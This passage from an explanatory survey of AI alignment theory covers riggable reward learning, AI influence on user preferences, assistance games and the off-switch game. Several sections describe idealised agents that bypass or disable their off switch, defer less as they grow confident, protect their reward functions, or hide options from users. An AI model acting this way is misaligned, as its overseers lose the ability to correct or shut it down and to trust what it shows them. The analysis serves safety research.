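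| Design | Acting at once | Asking truthfully | Forcing "R1" | Response to an unexpected correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual answer** | 5 | 8 | 5 | ignores it if the owner wouldn't have made it under the default policy |
| **Compensation** | 5 | 5 | 5 | switches, but won't pay to keep the channel open |
| **Present function, ignoring later changes** | 5 | 5 | 5 | switches, but doesn't plan for it |
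| **What the owner really wants** | 5 | 8 | 5 | treats it as evidence, which its model may discount |

None of the four designs gains by forcing the answer. Two of them would give something up to ask a question, but they can also disregard what people tell them. The other two always switch when corrected and have no reason to ask. Giving something up for an answer makes sense only if the answer is about something fixed, and a correction is then just more evidence about that thing. If the agent must obey every correction, the correction itself sets the objective. Anyone who can influence the correction, usually including the agent, can then influence the objective.

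This is why Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People decide what to modify partly in response to what the agent does. If praising the owner's dinner parties makes her more likely to replace "do what I would have said" with "always cook", then the expected reward function depends on whether the robot praises her. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and modify.

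Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that both learns about a fixed objective and plans as though nobody will ever change its learning process. This agent has a reason to ask questions and no reason to resist engineers who replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The process as a whole is still riggable, since the agent's acts can affect what the engineers do, but the agent ignores this when it plans.

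It is less certain that training can produce an agent that plans this way. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may do so naturally, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the acts the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that protect their reward functions. A designer's choice of algorithm could therefore unintentionally determine whether the agent protects its reward function.

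### When there is no fixed wish to learn

The latent design works only if the agent can't influence its owner's wishes. If living with the agent changes what she wants, there is again a causal path from its actions, through her wishes, to its reward.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this case by making the person's reward function part of the changing state of the world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at that step, showing them every time gives running totals of −100, 0 and 100, so the total is positive from the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly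 pursue this objective.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him a believer, pulling him back whenever he drifts away. Retraining may not help, because a Bob who has been kept a believer may ask the system to keep doing this.

The counterfactual remedy judges the system by the preferences Bob would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this can fail. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant pushed him into poetry, he would come to hate the life and rate it at −10 at every step. Without the assistant he would keep his ambition, so an assistant that serves those preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one even though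 he hates it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. Yet some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people, and these cases can be mathematically identical to Bob's. If the videos were piano lessons that he hated until he had taken one, the numbers could be the same, but many people would want the system to persist.

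The replies address this lack of a standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add a way to evaluate preference changes, and it includes the development of people's evaluations in what a system should be aligned with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than one user, and cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". A regulator would still have to decide which influences are acceptable.

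More evidence about Bob wouldn't settle that. Carroll and colleagues assume the designers already know all his possible reward functions and what causes him to change from one to another, and the difficulty remains. The system is still coherent, because any rule for scoring complete histories, including the changes in Bob, gives it an ordinary objective. A value learner could hold credences about which of Bob's selves should count. But those would be credences in moral claims, and the designers would again have to choose an exchange rate, this time between the sceptic's −100 and the believer's +100.

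## Whether uncertainty makes the agent accept correction

A robot that tries to do what its owner really wants treats her corrections as evidence of what she wants, so it obeys a correction only if it finds the evidence strong enough. The correction that matters most for safety is switching the robot off. Researchers at Berkeley have argued that a robot unsure of its objective will let people switch it off without any special programming, and they have a short proof for the simplest case.

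### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the assistance approach. An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on something only the human knows, and the robot has to learn about it from what she does.

Because the human is also a player, she can choose her acts to teach the robot. In one example, she can make two office items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, while the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1 and treats every split as equally likely. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers staples, estimates their value at 0.75 on average and makes 90 of them, which are worth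 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains about 4 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the human and the robot have at least one optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's credences about the reward. Under such a policy, an order that changes neither the state nor those credences has no effect on what the robot does.

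### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. A robot is considering an act worth U to a human, where U is negative if the act would harm her. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose she knows U and always decides correctly. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold when the robot averages over its credences, so

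E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expectation. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some credence to U being positive and some to its being negative. This is Good's theorem again, with her decision as the free observation.

The result requires the owner's decision to depend on U. A lightning strike that cut the power at random would carry no information about the act, so a robot that waited for it could expect only an average of the value of acting and the value of being off. A robot that models its owner's decision as random in this way has no reason to leave the switch to her.

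People also make mistakes. Let U be +10 with credence p and −10 otherwise, and let the owner decide wrongly with probability e in either case. Then

acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When p is above 1/2, acting is better than switching off, so the robot waits only if 10p − 10e is more than 20p − 10. That simplifies to e < 1 − p.

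| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting at once** | 2 | 9.8 |
| **Waiting, if she never errs** | 6 | 9.9 |
| **Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time** | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| **Waiting, if she errs 30% of the time** | 3 | 6.9 |
| **The robot waits if her error rate is below** | 40% | 1% |

The robot's chance of doing harm by acting is 1 − p, so it defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes about the act than it would. If a bad act did more harm, the robot would also defer to less reliable people. With a harm of 100 instead of 10, the robot with p = 0.99 would defer to anyone who erred less than about 9 per cent of the time.

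Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should have some distrust of the human. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They model an adult who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

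A designer might respond by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the robot's value to its users, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was steeper when the robot had more acts to choose from.

### Deference that wears off

The robot leaves its switch alone because doing so serves its one fixed aim, which it desires by necessity in Lewis's sense. As the robot learns, the switch becomes less useful for that aim. Suppose p starts at 0.6 and the robot makes independent observations of its owner, each correct 80 per cent of the time. If three in a row favour the act, p rises to about 0.99, and the highest error rate the robot will tolerate from her falls from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent.

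Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The LessWrong entry on *updated deference* describes designers who hope to tell a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. But the machine may do better by learning the target from observing the designers, after which it has no further reason to defer.

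Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that leads to the same result. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. Suppose p is 0.6 and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, so waiting for her is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study her past behaviour, and this gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time, doing so would be worth 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5. Afterwards, p would be about 0.97 or 0.07, and either way her verdict would not be reliable enough to change what the robot did.

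Defenders of assistance games can reply that such a robot is right to disobey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U should wait only for a perfectly rational human. They find this unsurprising, since a robot that knows what its owner wants should prevent her mistakes. If the robot's prior and its model of people are correct, it is right 99 times in 100 when its credence is 0.99. An owner who errs 5 per cent of the time would then do worse by her own standards if she kept her veto.

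That answer is sound if the robot's prior is sound, but one reason to want an off switch is that the prior may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example in which people think they have built an AI to pursue their preferences, and it announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI might well ask which colour they prefer, because it is unsure about that, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

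### When the robot's list of objectives is wrong

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it accepts correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The creators therefore decide what counts as a correction, whereas the robot in the off-switch game acts on its own estimate of what they want.

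*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) shows that a robot can be uncertain about what the human values and still ignore correction. In its example, the robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky act is therefore worth 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the risky act's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so a robot with this error prefers the risky act whatever anyone tells it. In 5 per cent of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1. These cases lower the human's expected value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

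Carey then adds an off switch, which works at one point along the risky path.

| How the robot treats the switch | Human's expected result with the best instructions |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey | negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | at least 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can take a route that avoids the switch | negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | zero, because a working robot shuts down too |
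| As above, with a reward equal to what it would otherwise expect, and a small cost for avoiding the switch | positive |
| The same, with a small gain for avoiding the switch | negative |

The last two rows show a familiar weakness of indifference methods, which is that a trivial side benefit can decide what the robot does.

The inequality from the off-switch game explains the top row. The faulty robot is unsure about θ, but every value of U it considers possible is positive, so max(U, 0) always equals U and the robot gains nothing by waiting. An order to shut down can't convince it that U is negative, so it will attribute the order to human error.

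A trial period doesn't always solve this. Carey discusses a proposal in which the robot obeys at first while checking how well its model predicts the human's orders, and goes on obeying if the predictions are poor. But if its software can't distinguish a good act from a bad one and gives both the same label, the robot will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and perform the bad act from then on.

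Carey grants that the earlier theorems apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors. He doubts that designers will meet this condition, because reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable and they will need shortcuts. He would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, in a robot that has a slight incentive to keep it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt about the list, which is whether a person has a utility function at all, not just which one she has. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there may be no true U for the robot to estimate. Its credence could still concentrate on whichever candidate best fitted her behaviour, and it would then defer less and less, just as if that candidate were correct.

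### When the human and the robot see different things

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational and the payoffs shared. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

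| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, she does best to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They both do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. So under the best policy for the user, the assistant bypasses her half the time.

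The assistant can still always defer in optimal play if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has seen. But smaller improvements in what she knows or what it can tell her can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy has it run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to hardly ever waiting when it can send one more kind of message. In both cases the added information makes a better joint plan possible, and that plan involves less deference.

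An assistant that shares its user's goals may also have reason to hide things from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe a user who lists the available versions of a software package without knowing which ones will work on her machine. The assistant knows but can't message her, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal on its own deprives her of information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

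This reason disappears if the assistant can tell her, though Emmons and colleagues expect that in practice messages will take time and people will misread them. The assistant might also interfere to find out what she wants. For example, it might make two similar computers look different so that her choice reveals which kind she prefers. It doesn't need to do this if she can state her preference.

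Human error can give an assistant a reason to withhold information even when no private information is involved. Suppose one of two command options is better than the other, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better, so a user who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. Suppose also that she is more likely to choose the wrong option when less seems to be at stake. In Emmons and colleagues' error model, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

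They also simulated a choice among five products in 30,000 trials. The user knew one attribute of each product. The assistant knew another attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding any product lowered the average result. As it knew more, hiding more products began to improve the average result. When the user's choices were almost random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products and so choose for her.

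These results are about ideal players in small games, and they don't show how often a real assistant would face such incentives. In practice, though, they mean that a user who finds that an assistant has bypassed her or hidden something can't tell from that alone whether it shares her aims.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by giving the assistant a separate utility for keeping the switch within reach. It proves that, in a single step, such an assistant waits in the cases where one that only maximized expected reward would not, and that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. In the file example, an assistant that always waits earns 1 instead of 7/4, but the guarantee that it waits doesn't depend on its credences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names two requirements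 besides uncertainty in its title. A utility is non-Archimedean if some goods outweigh any amount of others. If keeping the switch within reach were such a good, the switch would stay protected however high p rose.

### Assistants that learn from corrections

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) handled far more goals in a Minecraft building game. Only the player, not the assistant, knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if correct and loses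 1 if wrong.

Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did little, apparently because what they learned most clearly at first was that touching blocks usually loses points. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next moves, and a separate search procedure to plan from those predictions. The researchers trained it with a simulated player built from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert.

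| Assistant | Actions by the simulated player | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness out of 5, rated by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 245 | – | – |
| **Trained to imitate an expert** | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| **AssistanceZero** | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| **Human expert** | – | – | 4.0 |

The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections without being specifically trained to do so. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. This is how an assistance game should work, but the conditions were favourable. The player could see the plan of the house, so her corrections were good evidence of the goal, and the goal was always an arrangement of blocks that the assistant could represent. Laidlaw and colleagues were also measuring helpfulness, and a player who removes a block is not trying to shut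 the assistant down.

Even with the right goal on its list, a robot can misjudge a correction that fits more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can learn if it assumes that people do whatever is best for their goal. The household robot that must either cook or weed starts with credence 1/2 that its owner wants dinner, and it will weed only if that credence falls below 3/8. Suppose she wants the garden weeded, and two acts would suit that goal equally well. If she wanted dinner, those two acts and a third would all suit it equally well. When she does one of the first two, the robot's credence that she wants dinner falls only to (1/3)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4, so it keeps cooking even though she acted sensibly.

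The paper's remedy is for her to choose acts that teach the robot what she wants, and for the robot to interpret them as teaching. If both know that she would use the third act to ask for dinner, the robot can infer from either of the other two that she wants the garden weeded, and it weeds the garden.
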